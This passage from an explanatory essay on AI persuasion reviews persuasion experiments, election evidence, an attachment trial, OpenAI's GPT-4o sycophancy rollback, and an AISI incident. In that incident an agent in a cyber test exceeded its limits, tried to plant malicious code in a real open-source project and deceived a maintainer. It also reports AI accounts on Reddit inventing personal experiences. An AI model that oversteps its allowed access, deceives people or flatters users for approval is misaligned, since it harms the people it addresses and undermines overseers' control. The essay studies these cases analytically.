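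The covert group was also hearing arguments against its existing views, whereas an engineer who asks for advice may have no view yet. But the engineer still has the test copy.

Velez and colleagues randomly assigned which users received the covert arguments, so they can attribute the small shift in opinion to the hidden instruction. As in the experiments on readers, the aim came from the researchers, not from a reward. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that a company could achieve more by training a model to persuade, and that their users knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material.

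### The missing effects on elections

Karthik Tadepalli and Felix Simon argue that AI is generally less persuasive in ordinary life than in studies. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that AI is more persuasive than skilled humans in experiments, but sees no sign of a comparable effect on politics or social media.

Tadepalli's main example is the US midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of it. Democrats beat the polls by about four points in key races. If the advertisements had changed many minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have been the ones to beat the polls. One campaign that used a chatbot to canvass by text message got replies from only 1.7% of the voters it targeted. He also cites OpenAI's first report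 on foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT, in which none of the five operations gained a real audience.

Simon (2026), who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, says in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that persuading people is the easy part, getting their attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Tadepalli similarly notes that people in experiments volunteer their attention and treat the AI as a trusted source.

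The election results are reasonable evidence against a large, general shift in opinion, but they could not reveal influence on a small number of people. Of the voters who replied to the canvassing chatbot, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is at most 0.34% of those targeted. If the chatbot shifted their votes by 21 percentage points, as the open conversation did for basic income, support among all the targeted voters would rise by about 0.07 points. Even if everyone who replied had moved that much, the rise would be only 0.36 points, less than a tenth of the polling error, so the results would have looked much the same whether the chatbot was useless or as persuasive as the AIs in the experiments.

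The other evidence has gaps too. Unlike a chatbot, an advertisement cannot answer a viewer's objections, and polls go wrong for many reasons. OpenAI's reports include only the operations it discovered, so they would omit any that succeeded unnoticed.

Even in a careful experiment, an average can also hide rare effects. A shift of 0.034 standard deviations could mean that everyone in the covert group moved very slightly, or that one person in fifty moved by more than two points on the five-point scale and nobody else moved. If an AI led one user in 10,000 into a dangerous act, a study of 1,422 people would have an 87% chance of seeing no such case. At that rate, a product with 100 million users would produce about 10,000 cases. The model that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated ratings similarly targeted a small minority of users, and its average test scores hardly changed.

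Detecting rare cases of influence requires records of what people did after reading particular answers. For example, a hospital could compare the changes its engineers made to live systems with the advice the AI had just given them. Election results don't link votes to particular answers, and Tadepalli limits his argument to political and social-media persuasion.

Linch (2026) shares much of this scepticism. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch guesses that AI's overall persuasive ability in the world lies between that of a typical person and a typical professional. But Linch also describes an exception, in which researchers from Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts changed minds more successfully than about 98% of the forum's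 users, and some made up personal experiences.

These readers were unpaid and did not know they were in a study, so the AI's success did not depend on a laboratory setting. Simon considers getting people's attention the main obstacle, but these readers had asked for arguments against their opinions, so the AI already had theirs. An operator who asks the AI a question also gives it their attention, so this obstacle protects operators much less than it protects voters.

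### Attachment to a friendlier chatbot

A long working relationship might make an operator easier to influence. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested how a chatbot's manner affects people's attachment to it. In the study, from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, 2,028 British adults each talked to a version of the open model Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

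The researchers created five versions by strengthening or weakening a pattern in the model's internal activity. These ranged from a cold, formal version to one that expressed emotions, claimed experiences of its own and took a personal interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned which version each person received, whether they discussed personal or political subjects, and whether the model could draw on earlier conversations. In a parallel trial, another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

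| Outcome, on a scale from 0 to 100 | Warm versions compared with cold versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was, first session | +11 |
| How engaging the AI was, twentieth session | +4 |
| How helpful the AI was | No clear difference |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

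As the month went on, people found the warm versions less engaging but felt sadder when conversations ended. About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would show this pattern. Moderate warmth had the strongest effects, while the warmest version put some people off.

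At the end of a month of conversations, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI. Using a warm version of the AI had no discernible benefit for their emotional or social health.

These results differ from the earlier grooming example, in which an AI gave up reward on one answer to get higher scores later. The warm versions had their largest advantage in the first session. A reward based on ratings from a single session would overstate how much people would like a warm AI in the long run. Rewarding ratings over the whole month would still favour warmth, but by less. Rewarding return visits might favour it more, since people's intention to seek AI companionship increased. Kirk and colleagues did not train a model on any of these rewards.

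Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, they can attribute the differences in attachment to the AI's warmth. People were also about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month of use as after a single conversation, but they weren't randomly assigned to these two trials, so other differences between the groups may explain the result.

Attachment also differs from obedience. The measure of reliance included acting on the AI's advice, but nobody tested whether attached users would follow bad advice. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that a review of 12 studies found insufficient evidence of true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. This is compatible with the four-week trial, in which most people did not come to want the AI more while liking it less. For the engineer, the more relevant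 result may be that warmth did not make the AI seem more helpful.

### The GPT-4o flattery episode

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

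OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the user ratings probably increased the flattery further.

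OpenAI released the new version after standard evaluations looked good and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable results over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had convinced the company that the model was behaving badly. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm, then spent about a day restoring the previous version. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's first statement about the episode, attributed the problem to paying too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of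 ChatGPT develops over time.

OpenAI added users' approval to the reward, and the model became more flattering. This is the closest commercial counterpart to the experiments that trained models on simulated thumbs-up ratings. But OpenAI changed several things at once, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed. To find out, the company would have to compare otherwise identical models trained with and without the new signal, and it published no such comparison.

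If users in the early test approved of the flattering version while they were using it, their ratings were a poor warning of harm, as readers' ratings were in several experiments. OpenAI's account describes what the model wrote, but not how many people took the impulsive actions it encouraged.

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, GPT-5. Many users campaigned to get the old model back, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. The version they wanted was the one that remained after OpenAI withdrew a flattering update in April. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that some users of AI companions grieve when a company changes their companion's personality. But people can also miss a product because it suited their work. The campaign doesn't show which of these motives users had, or that the model encouraged anyone to defend it.

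Several lawsuits against OpenAI allege that ChatGPT encouraged users' delusions. A saved conversation can show what the chatbot wrote, and sometimes that a belief became more extreme as the conversation continued, but it can't by itself show what the user would have believed or done without the chatbot, particularly if they were already unwell. Investigators would also need evidence from before the conversations began, such as medical records or accounts from people who knew the user.

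### The July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found an AI trying to influence a real person during a test in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report*, from August, describes an evaluation in which AI agents, which are models that can use tools and take many steps without supervision, had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. One agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used deception to try to persuade one of the people who maintain the project to accept it, but that person refused.

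AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and identified 19 actions, across 10 runs, that went beyond the limits of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (about 3%).

These percentages are a poor guide to how often the behaviour would occur elsewhere. A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort. Later agents found and reused material that earlier ones had left online, so the runs were not independent. AISI had also deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear impossible to solve within its limits.

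That mistake does not fully explain what happened, because agents also exceeded the limits in runs where they had everything they needed. Nobody had told them to deceive people or specifically forbidden it. AISI does not know when the main agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it believed the situation was fictional. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

Outside experts drew different conclusions in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, thought the agents had done what people built and asked them to do, in a permissive environment. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, was more concerned that agents from several developers had chosen unauthorised routes when these seemed useful. Ciaran Martin, the first head of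 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, blamed the lack of monitoring during the tests.

Mitchell's point applies more to the break-in than to the deception. A request to solve a technical challenge doesn't obviously include a request to mislead a stranger. The case therefore supports the claim that an AI may try to manipulate a person because that would help with its task, even when nobody has given it that aim. The records can show what the agent did and in what order. To find out which conditions caused it, researchers would have to repeat the test and change one condition at a time, for instance by adding an explicit rule against deceiving people.

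The agent used internet access to find and contact its target, an outsider rather than its operator. A text-only AI answering the hospital engineer could not have done this. Yet the code still needed the maintainer's approval, which the agent tried to get by writing to them. AISI credits human caution with stopping the worst outcomes, but says the margin was narrow in several cases. The maintainer was judging unsolicited code from a stranger, while the engineer would be judging advice from a system that the hospital had installed and told its staff to use.
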